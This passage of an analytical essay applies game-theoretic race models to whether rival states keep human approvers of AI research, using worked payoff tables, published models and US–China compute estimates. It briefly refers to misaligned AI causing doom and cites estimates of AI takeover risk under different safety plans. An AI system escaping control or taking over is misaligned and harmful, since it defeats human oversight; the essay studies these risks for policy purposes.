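State A can also do everything right and still suffer a disaster because State B didn't. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an extreme form of this problem, the weakest-link public good. He imagined an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than the most careless neighbour.

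If AI safety works like the sea wall, A's approvers are valuable only if B keeps its own. Once B has dismissed its approvers, A might as well do the same and gain the speed. This is an assurance game, so the objection supports the shared-interest view in one respect. But restraint in such a game is fragile, especially when many states are involved. If each of ten other states has an independent 95 per cent chance of being careful, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that all of them will be.

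AI safety probably doesn't work quite like this. Suppose each careless state has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a global disaster. If A and B are both careless, the total risk is 19 per cent, and A can cut it by 9 percentage points, to 10 per cent, by becoming careful. If B is already careful, the same change by A cuts the risk by 10 points, to zero. A's care is therefore worth almost as much when B is careless as when B is careful. The sea wall is a better model if B's system is almost certain to cause the disaster on its own, or if only the first superintelligence matters and B is almost certain to build it.

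Where the weakest link does decide the outcome, A may do best to help B become safer, so Danzig's advice to help opponents makes sense even for a government that distrusts them. In an example from Grace, an AI that its makers have failed to align has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of coming first, but half of that player's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. In Grace's model, the player should still put everything into safety and let the rival win.

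In Grace's example, a rival that aligns its AI has a 95 per cent chance of creating a future as good as the one the player would have created. The result depends on this assumption, which many governments would reject. If the rival's victory meant subjection, making the rival's AI safer would be worth much less to the player, and the same model would probably favour speed.

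## How beliefs about risk and speed decide which game it is

The game can change with beliefs about whether a rival's victory would mean subjection, how dangerous acceleration is, and how much speed it gains. Two published models represent such beliefs as payoffs. In each, the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game at a certain level of risk. That level differs between the models, mainly because one is about slower development and the other about a halt.

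### When restraint means slower development

In the model that Abraham and colleagues built at the research organisation RAND, two countries choose once, at the same time, between baseline and accelerated development of AGI. Exactly one of them will develop it, and that country gets F while the other gets L. (The RAND report calls these payoffs A and B, but here those letters name the two states.) If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other still develops it first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c* from a riskier AGI.

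The four payoffs follow directly:

- R = 0.5F + 0.5L
- T = (1 − *x*)F + *x*L − *c*
- P = 0.5F + 0.5L − *c*
- S = *x*F + (1 − *x*)L − *c*

A state would accelerate against a restrained rival if T is above R. The difference, T − R, is (0.5 − *x*)(F − L) − *c*. The first part, *g*, is the gain from accelerating alone, which is the speed advantage, 0.5 − *x*, multiplied by the winner's advantage, F − L. If *g* is larger than *c*, T is above R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if *c* is larger, R is above T and it is an assurance game. The other comparisons can't change which game it is, because R is always above P by *c* and P is always above S by *g*.

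Suppose coming first is worth 100 to State A, coming second is worth 40, and a state that keeps its approvers when its rival doesn't has a 30 per cent chance of coming first. Then *g* is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The first two rows of the table differ only in the loss from acceleration. In the third row, that loss is still 20, but the approvers slow A so much that it has only a 10 per cent chance of beating a rival without them.

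| *x* | *g* | *c* | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 6 | 70 | 76 | 64 | 52 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 12 | 20 | 70 | 62 | 50 | 38 | assurance game |
| 0.1 | 24 | 20 | 70 | 74 | 50 | 26 | prisoner's dilemma |

If a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 200, a *c* of 6 means that acceleration adds 3 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and a *c* of 20 means that it adds 10. The tipping point, where *c* equals *g*, is an added risk of 6 percentage points when *x* is 0.3 and 12 when *x* is 0.1. Two officials could therefore agree that dismissing the approvers adds 10 points of risk, but disagree about which game it is because they have different estimates of how much time the approvers take.

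Speed alone can raise the tipping point to at most 15 per cent. That is where it would be if a state with approvers had no chance against one without them, which would make *g* 0.5 × 60 = 30. The tipping point can go higher only if the winner's advantage grows or the disaster becomes less severe. If the loser could count on a payoff of 70 instead of 40, perhaps because the winner had promised to share the benefits, *g* would fall from 12 to 6 and the tipping point from 6 to 3 per cent.

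As before, only the risk that acceleration adds counts, because any other danger lowers all four payoffs equally. Estimates of the added risk are rough. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under the most cautious of five plans and at 75 per cent with almost no dedicated effort. These are one person's judgments, and human approval is only a small part of what separates the plans, but the gap is so wide that even a small part matters. If approvers accounted for a tenth of the gap, removing them would add 6.8 percentage points of risk, which is just past the tipping point when *x* is 0.3 and well short of it when *x* is 0.1.

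### When restraint means that nobody builds

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the LessWrong post cited earlier for its 1 per cent figure, models a halt to building superintelligence. Its author, who teaches philosophy, was replying to people who say that an agreement to stop can't work. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that nuclear deterrence is a bad guide because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. Ash thought the logic of deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

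In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds, so R is 0. A side that builds alone is certain to be first. With probability *p* it loses control of its AI, and both sides then suffer a disaster of size D. Otherwise it wins V and the other side loses V. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and the gains and losses cancel out on average. The payoffs are therefore:

- R = 0
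- T = (1 − *p*)V − *p*D
- P = −*p*D
- S = −(1 − *p*)V − *p*D

Here P is above S whenever *p* is below one, so the type of game again depends on whether T is above R. Setting T to zero gives (1 − *p*)V = *p*D, and so *p* = V/(V + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that level of risk and an assurance game above it.

If the value of winning (V) is 10 and the harm from doom (D) is 90, the tipping point is a 10 per cent risk of doom. At a 5 per cent risk, a lone builder expects 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, which is better than the zero it gets if nobody builds. At 20 per cent it expects 8 − 18 = −10, so it would rather not build as long as the other side doesn't. If D is 99 times V, the tipping point falls to 1 per cent. Ash's tipping point of 50 per cent is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

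The post applies this to the people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more. If they also consider doom at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should want a halt that everyone observes. But executives have said much less about how bad doom would be relative to winning than about how likely it is.

An exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 gives more direct evidence of what executives want. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) recounts that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Many officials have said that they can't hold back while a rival presses on, which puts P above S. These two executives went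 further and put R above T. This is easy to say about a pause that nobody expects, and neither man speaks for a government, but an honest player in a prisoner's dilemma would have said no.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division for two firms that can each permanently stop development and keep the technology they already have. Each firm compares the percentage rate at which further development would raise its profits with the rate at which it would bring disaster. If the profit rate is higher, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the disaster rate is higher, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival also stops.

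### Why the fear of losing counts in one model and not the other

The formula V/(V + D) doesn't include the loss from coming second, so that loss, however large, can't turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The post's author makes this point in reply to Ash, who had stressed how badly a state would fare if its rival built first.

This is because the tipping point depends only on R and T, the payoffs when the rival has stopped. If B isn't building, A can't lose to B. The fear of losing affects only P and S. If losing were scored at −100 instead of −10, the tipping point would stay at 10 per cent, but the trust required at a 20 per cent risk would rise from 44 to 81 per cent.

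In the RAND model, one state comes second even when both restrain themselves. State A has a 50 per cent chance of coming second if both states keep their approvers, and a 30 per cent chance if only A drops them. Accelerating against a restrained rival is therefore partly a way to avoid defeat. If A valued defeat at −100 instead of 40, *g* would be 0.2 × 200 = 40, and the tipping point would rise from 6 to 20 per cent.

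So Ash's worry is a good objection to an agreement under which both states keep competing, but more slowly. It is not a good objection to a halt. This is awkward for advocates of human oversight, because the milder agreement is the one that fear of defeat can break.

### Which model fits human oversight

A's approval rule lets research continue, so the RAND model fits it better. Both laboratories are still trying to build AGI, one will probably succeed first, and each state must consider what happens if the other state's laboratory does. The LessWrong model fits Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma and proposals such as that of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research while people keep using today's safe applications.

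The approval rule could resemble a halt if the approvers refused every experiment above some level of danger. A state that dropped the rule would then have no competitors. But approvers who accept most proposals and refuse a few slow the race without stopping it, and the companies that paused in 2026 behaved this way.

The two models also depend on different risks. A lone builder that continues while others halt has no competitor to outrun, so it can build carefully and keep its human approvers. Its reason to hold back should be the risk that remains even with those approvers in place. The decision about whether to keep oversight depends instead on the risk that approvers remove.

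We can compare the two using the earlier numbers, in which coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, a disaster subtracts 200 and *x* is 0.3. A lone builder gets 100 minus 200 times the risk of disaster. If each state values a world without AGI at 70, a lone builder does worse than it would without AGI when the risk is above 15 per cent. The tipping point for dropping approvers is still an added risk of 6 per cent.

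| Risk with approvers | Risk without approvers | Game over oversight | Game over a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 20% | prisoner's dilemma | assurance game |
| 1% | 8% | assurance game | prisoner's dilemma |

In the first row, A thinks AI is dangerous and oversight nearly useless, so it would honour a halt if B did, but would cheat on an agreement to keep approvers. In the second, A thinks approvers make AI fairly safe, so it would keep them if B did, but would break a halt. Showing that one kind of restraint is an assurance game is therefore no evidence about the other.

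### When the rival is already accelerating

In both models, once B accelerates, A does better to accelerate too, however bad the disaster would be. This favours the handicap view. In the RAND model, the difference between P and S is *g* and does not depend on *c*, because A suffers the full harm once B accelerates, whether or not A does too.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and builds a model on it. Two states are about to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer equally. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it is aligned, deployment costs 8 and each state loses 200 in a disaster. With a prize of *v*, the leader expects 0.8*v* − 40 − 8 and the follower expects −40. Both expect the same loss of 40 from disaster, so leading is better whenever *v* is above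 10. But the leader expects an overall gain only if *v* is above 60. Between 10 and 60, each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off. This range is the "suicide region" described in the Lowy Institute commentary. If the disaster loss were 400, the region would stretch from 10 to 110, because the larger loss would raise the prize needed for an overall gain without weakening the incentive to lead.

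Tan presents this as a reply to Abraham and colleagues, who ask what states would choose before a race begins. Tan instead assumes that the rival is already racing. The two results are compatible because Tan's concerns the right-hand column of the payoff table, where B accelerates, and the tipping point concerns the left-hand column.

Both the cancellation and the Lowy commentary's argument fail if A's own acceleration adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among their model's limits. Their model also applies the full penalty when one state accelerates but the careful state still comes first. That is hard to reconcile with a world in which a single AGI determines the outcome, unless the careless state's systems can cause a disaster without winning.

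A accelerates against a restrained rival if *g* exceeds the harm its acceleration would add, and against an accelerating rival if *g* exceeds the harm it would add on top of B's. An assurance game needs *g* to be less than the first harm but greater than the second, so A's restraint must prevent less harm when B accelerates than when B is restrained.

The RAND assumption has at least two plausible alternatives. In the first, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the danger depends on whether the winner was careful. With an *x* of 0.3, A's acceleration adds 70 per cent of the possible harm if B is restrained, and 30 per cent if B accelerates too. In the second, described earlier as the alternative to the sea wall, each accelerating state runs its own independent risk. The table uses the earlier payoffs, with a *g* of 12 and a loss of 200 from a disaster. Each risk in the table is the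 chance that acceleration causes a disaster.

| Source of the danger | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any acceleration brings the full risk | below 6% | above 6% | never |
| Only the winner's AI is dangerous | below 8.6% | 8.6% to 20% | above 20% |
| Each accelerating state adds its own risk | below 6% | 6% to 6.4% | above 6.4% |

In the last row the assurance game almost disappears. At a 10 per cent risk per state, A's acceleration adds 20 to the expected harm if B is restrained and 18 if it isn't. Both are more than the 12 that A gains by accelerating, so A keeps its approvers whatever B does. The payoffs are R = 70, T = 62, S = 38 and P = 32, which is a form of harmony. The assurance game returns only when the risk per state is above about 94 per cent, because B's carelessness is then so likely to end in disaster that A's hardly matters.

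The LessWrong model changes in the same way. It assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, but its author grants in a comment that harmony becomes possible if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom. Suppose the loser's AI is just as dangerous as the winner's. If B builds and keeps control, A loses V by staying out. Building gives A an even chance of winning but adds a probability *p* of losing D. Staying out is better when *p*D exceeds V. If D is nine times V, harmony begins when *p* passes 11.1 per cent, just above the tipping point of 10 per cent.

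Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player, a position close to the harmony view. The calculation supports this if careless states add to each other's danger and the gain from speed is modest. A large speed advantage can change this result. When only the winner's AI is dangerous and *x* is 0.1, the game is not harmony at any level of risk, because a restrained A wins so rarely that its caution prevents few of B's disasters.

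If the danger more than doubles when both states accelerate, the result can be chicken. Suppose the added danger takes 6 points off each side's payoff when one state accelerates and 20 when both do, perhaps because two frightened governments abandon checks that either would have kept if it had accelerated alone. With a *g* of 12, T is 76, R is 70, S is 52 and P is 50. Chicken arises here under ordinary conditions, whereas the RAND model as published requires odd ones that its appendix dismisses as unrealistic, such as a careful state being more likely to come first.

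### When slowing down alone reduces the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, described earlier, if a leader at the safety threshold slows to the speed of safety research, both sides are safe until its rival catches up.

In the simplest case, disaster strikes at a constant rate whenever the leader is beyond the threshold. As before, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction *s* of the maximum speed of development. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, profits grow faster by (1 − *s*)(α − β). When the disaster rate is lower than this, permanent joint pacing can't be an equilibrium. If the rival always races, a leader that slows down alone gives up (1 − *s*)α in profit growth. When the disaster rate is higher than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a time, so universal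 racing isn't an equilibrium. Between the two levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in an assurance game.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research advancing at half the maximum speed, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. At nine tenths of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research favours restraint at lower levels of risk, because a firm that moves only as fast as that research gives up less growth. The nearest equivalent in the RAND model would be quicker approvers, who raise *x* and so reduce *g*.

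Surprisingly, stronger rivalry makes restraint easier here. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, so that the firms care mostly about their relative position, the lower level falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and joint pacing becomes possible at much smaller risks. In the RAND model, a larger winner's advantage makes restraint harder. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms see each other's progress at once. A firm that speeds up gains no real lead before its rival responds, and the two end up in a race in which neither pulls ahead. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their newest models for a time, cheating becomes more attractive again. A and B can't see into each other's laboratories, so for now the RAND result is the better guide to them.

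### If both states want AI sooner

In the RAND model, AGI is worth the same whenever it arrives. But a government may value AGI more if it arrives sooner. If AGI would cure diseases or raise incomes, each year of delay postpones those benefits, even if the government has no rival.

Suppose that mutual restraint delays AGI enough to lower each state's payoff by 10. R falls from 70 to 60, but the other payoffs do not change, because AGI still arrives early if anyone accelerates. With a *c* of 6, T is 76, P is 64 and S is 52. Mutual acceleration is now better than mutual restraint, so the game is deadlock. With a *c* of 20, T is 62 and P is 50, so the former assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The loss from delay adds to *g*, which raises the tipping point from 6 to 11 per cent.

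Abraham and colleagues mention a game in which mutual acceleration is best for both sides, but only if unsafe AI is a benefit rather than a harm, which they call implausible. Impatience is a more plausible cause of such a game. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the threshold for racing into three parts, due to discounting the future, the hazard that others bear, and the contest itself. An agreement between rivals can address the second and third parts but not the first, because it can't make a government more patient.

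Deadlock can also appear in the LessWrong model if losing is less bad than winning is good, because two builders then gain on average. If losing costs half of V and doom costs nine times V, both sides prefer a race to a halt when the risk is below 2.7 per cent. They are in a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 2.7 and 10 per cent, and in an assurance game when it is above 10 per cent.

### If the two governments disagree about the risk

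Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks. Suppose instead that country A thinks dropping approvers adds 10 points of risk and country B thinks it adds 3. The first two rows of the RAND table then give A the preferences of an assurance game and B those of a prisoner's dilemma. B accelerates no matter what A does. If A knows this, it accelerates too, because 50 is better than 38, so the less worried government decides the outcome for both.

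*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that beliefs matter more than facts here. When countries overfish, the fish disappear, and everyone can see that countries gain less from cheating than they did. Nothing comparable happens in an AI race. Stories of total victory "don't have to be true to drive the game", because decision-makers only have to believe them. On this account, the race stays a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players think they can race and win, but the example above suggests a worse possibility, that one such player is enough.

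A second kind of disagreement is about whose AI is safer. If A believes that its own laboratory is more careful than B's, it expects coming second to bring a greater risk of disaster as well as defeat. Tan calls the extra incentive to come first a "saviour premium". In the RAND model, it would increase the winner's advantage. If A thinks that B's AGI would be 15 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster with a loss of 200, the gap between first and second place grows from 60 to 90. With an *x* of 0.3, *g* is then 18, and the tipping point rises from 6 to 9 per cent.

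The premium also stops the tipping point from falling towards zero as the disaster gets worse. The tipping point never falls below 0.2 × 15, or 3 per cent, because a worse disaster makes it more urgent to keep the careless rival from coming first. If B holds the same belief about A, each will race to stop the other, and at least one of them will be wrong about its rival.

All of this assumes that people weigh the gain against the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether they do. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move, worth one step in a race, and an unsafe one, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

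Participants chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Their separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move, and people were more likely to play unsafe if the other player had just done so. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, but the evidence is weaker. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

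The participants weren't governments, and their setbacks harmed nobody else, so the experiment is weak evidence of where a real tipping point lies. It does suggest that moving a rival past the tipping point may take more than better estimates of the danger. Copying the other side's last move is a sensible way to play an assurance game, but one unsafe move, made out of fear or by mistake, can then set off a series of them.

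## Unequal rivals, repeated rounds and sabotage

The payoff tables so far mostly describe two equally strong states that choose once and can't interfere with each other. Real rivals differ in strength, revise their choices and can attack each other's laboratories. Any of these differences can change what State A gains by dismissing its approvers.

### Skill, hostility and the number of teams

Later models of unequal rivals mostly build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI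 works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. When it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures the importance of skill, because dropping all precautions gains a team the equivalent of at most one point of capability. If capabilities range up to 10, one point rarely changes the winner.

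In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it only makes a disaster more likely. With *n* teams, the two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*). Two bitter enemies with a μ of 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of such races would end in disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut safety the most because they have the least chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows every capability, the result depends on the gap between the best two. The second team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than that gap. The leader therefore sets its safety at the gap divided by *e*, which is just low enough that overtaking isn't worth the risk. With an *e* of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety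 level of 0.3. If the two teams are almost equally capable, the leader chooses almost no safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in the report.

| Teams | μ | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
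| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk falls when skill matters more or enmity is lower. Adding teams usually raises risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the winner of a large field is likely to be a strong team that felt able to be careful.

The percentages are alarming partly because the model never scores a disaster as worse than the worst kind of defeat, so bitter enemies have little to lose by gambling. This scoring builds the fourth premise of the handicap argument into the payoffs. A team that thought disaster ten times worse than losing would take much more care. The direction of the effects is therefore more useful than their size, and Armstrong and colleagues use it to recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge.

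### Knowing how far the rival has got

Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites this as a case in which ignorance of a rival's progress favoured speed over safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model seems to suggest the opposite, since the teams in it that know least are the safest.

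Emery-Xu and colleagues show that both can be right. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. Their model adds luck through a number, *m*, that they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6, and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 30. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a small sacrifice of safety then increases the chance of winning by more.

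When the states learn each other's capability, both relax if they turn out to be far apart, but both cut safety to get ahead if they turn out to be close. In an example with high enmity, the second effect outweighs the first only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, knowing each other's progress is safer than guessing at it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The rivals in this missile race were far apart but didn't know it. In the space race, by contrast, Sputnik's launch showed that the rivals were close, and President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite programme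 that he had not treated as urgent.

These cases are less independent than they look, because the boast and the launch came from the same government in the same month, and the United States responded to both by accelerating. They also show states spending more to move faster, which isn't quite the same as taking less care, so they make the model plausible but don't test it.

Both models concern knowledge of a rival's capability, which can be dangerous when the race is close. Neither gives a reason to hide from A that B has kept its approvers. An inspection that revealed B's staffing but not its latest results would let A confirm this without learning how capable B is, though it might be hard to design.

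Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case in which the loser's system adds to the danger. Both states then take less care, because each bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the resulting safety. This is a milder form of the weakest-link problem.

### A careful leader and a reckless follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Edward Roussel and colleagues describe a frontrunner and a laggard who compete to build superintelligence. Four numbers decide what each should do:

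- Δ is the capability gap between them.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. With a W of 1, defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −C.
- σ is technological uncertainty. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so a small σ means that the stronger state nearly always wins.

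A winner that paused causes no catastrophe, while a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing one. Racing against a state that pauses gives the racing state an extra 0.15 of capability.

The appendix gives four thresholds, two for each state, which reduce to two rules. Let *h* be the chance that the other state wins when both make the same choice, and let B stand here for 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when C is at least

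W(1 − *e*^−B)*h* / 0.15 − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when C is at least

0.85W(*e*^B − 1)*h* / 0.15 − 1.

(The *e* in these formulas is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) If W is 1 and σ is 0.1, the first threshold is about 5.18*h* − 1 and the second about 19.7*h* − 1. For equal states *h* is one half, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each state's best choice is to do what the other does.

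Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption both rivals race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, either mutual racing or mutual pausing is stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The figures in the next table are computed from the paper's formulas, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Δ | Leader's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
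|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 62% | C below 2.2 | 2.2 to 6.4 | never | above 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the leader pauses although it knows that the follower will race. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, but also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 per cent, because only a victory by the follower is now dangerous. If the follower paused too, it would have a 12 per cent chance of winning. Racing raises that to 38 per cent, which the follower considers worth the added danger.

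This is the clearest exception to the claim that a state must accelerate if its rival does. A state with a comfortable lead can keep its approvers even against a reckless rival, and if C is above 3.6, the leader's restraint makes restraint worthwhile for the follower too. Neither has to trust the other, because the follower can work out that the leader will pause in its own interest. With these values, trust stops mattering once the gap exceeds about 0.13.

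But a small gap can make matters worse. With a gap of 0.05 and a C of 2, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower would race either way, so both race. Two equal states with the same C might have agreed to pause.

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes restraint possible under more conditions. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ rises to 0.2 instead, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures luck, since one state always wins in the formulas, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

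The model is also less about a moratorium than the paper's subtitle suggests, because when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence and the other still loses. So the fear of losing matters even under mutual restraint, as it does in the RAND model of slower development. The results are therefore less relevant to a permanent halt and more relevant to A's approval rule, under which the race continues, but more carefully.

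The weakest part is the 15 per cent figure. Roussel and colleagues infer it from surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent, while median forecasts of extinction are often near 5 per cent. These surveys measured expectations of how advanced AI will turn out, but the model depends on how much risk racing adds compared with a perfectly safe alternative, which nobody has surveyed.

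The 15 per cent risk also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. At 5 per cent, the thresholds for equal states become 2.9 and 5.2. At 30 per cent, they become 0.6 and 21. A greater danger therefore appears to make trust matter over a much wider range, but only because the model assumes that a more dangerous race is also a faster one. If the risk is 5 per cent and the gain in speed is unchanged, the thresholds are 6.8 and 32. Equal states would then race unless they thought the gap between defeat and catastrophe was nearly seven times the gap between victory and defeat. A government that doubts the 15 per cent figure therefore has good reason to doubt the conclusion.

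### The American lead over China

The United States is currently ahead. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with roughly seven times as much computing power. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan described the lag as "several months or more".

Estimates for single sites suggest an even larger gap in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to infer how much electricity the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site appears to have as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips,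 with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

The ratio here is 14 to 1 and Wang's is 7 to 1 because one compares two sites and the other compares two countries. But the gap is unlikely to close soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and that export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

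These figures can be roughly converted into values of Δ, which has no unit, because a follower that races while the leader pauses makes up a gap of exactly 0.15. Suppose the American lead is seven months. If racing would gain China only five months on a restrained United States, Δ is about 0.2, as in the last row of the table. If it would gain 14 months, Δ is about 0.08 and trust still matters. With the values used above, the dividing line between these two cases is a gain of nearly eight months.

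China's chip shortage probably makes the gain smaller, because approvers cause little delay when experiments mostly wait for computing power. In that case the United States could keep its approvers at modest risk, and the handicap argument would apply mainly to China. But the lead in models is only months despite the large gap in computing power, so something other than chips, perhaps distillation, is helping Chinese laboratories keep up. If that continues, the two countries may be more evenly matched than their hardware suggests.

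It is also unclear whether a follower would gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that learn over time how to make a technology safer and can wait before using it. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related finding from that work, that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The Subversion world in the table assumes the greatest possible winner's advantage. Whether China would behave like the laggard in that world depends on how its government views an American victory, which we can't infer from the gap in chips.

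### When the choice comes round again

A government that keeps human approval this year can drop it next year. Repeating this choice often helps cooperation, because a state that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later. But repetition doesn't help if both states know which round is the last. Neither fears retaliation after that round, so both cheat in it. Since both expect this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

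An AGI race will end at some point, but nobody knows when, so Abraham and colleagues extend their single-choice model to a series of rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability and ends the game, with the payoffs described earlier. If it doesn't arrive, both states collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and choose again. Abraham and colleagues consider the "grim trigger" strategy, in which each state keeps to the slower pace until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good.

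In the earlier case in which a single choice is a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI arrives, each state gets 70 under mutual restraint, 64 under mutual acceleration, and 76 by accelerating alone. We now add invented interim returns for each round without AGI. Each state gets 3 under mutual restraint, 2 under mutual acceleration, and 4 by accelerating alone.

If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, permanent restraint is worth 97 to A, while cheating once, followed by mutual acceleration for the rest of the game, is worth 85. A gains from cheating only if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise it faces an average of nine further rounds of lower returns and a more dangerous AGI at the end. Restraint is therefore stable when the game is repeated, even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

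If AGI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is worth about 71 and cheating about 74. The punishment is just as severe, but it will probably never come, because the game is likely to end first. With these numbers, cheating is the better choice once the chance per round is above one half. The threat of retaliation weakens as the two states come to believe they are closer to AGI, so an agreement that works well today could fail when it is most needed.

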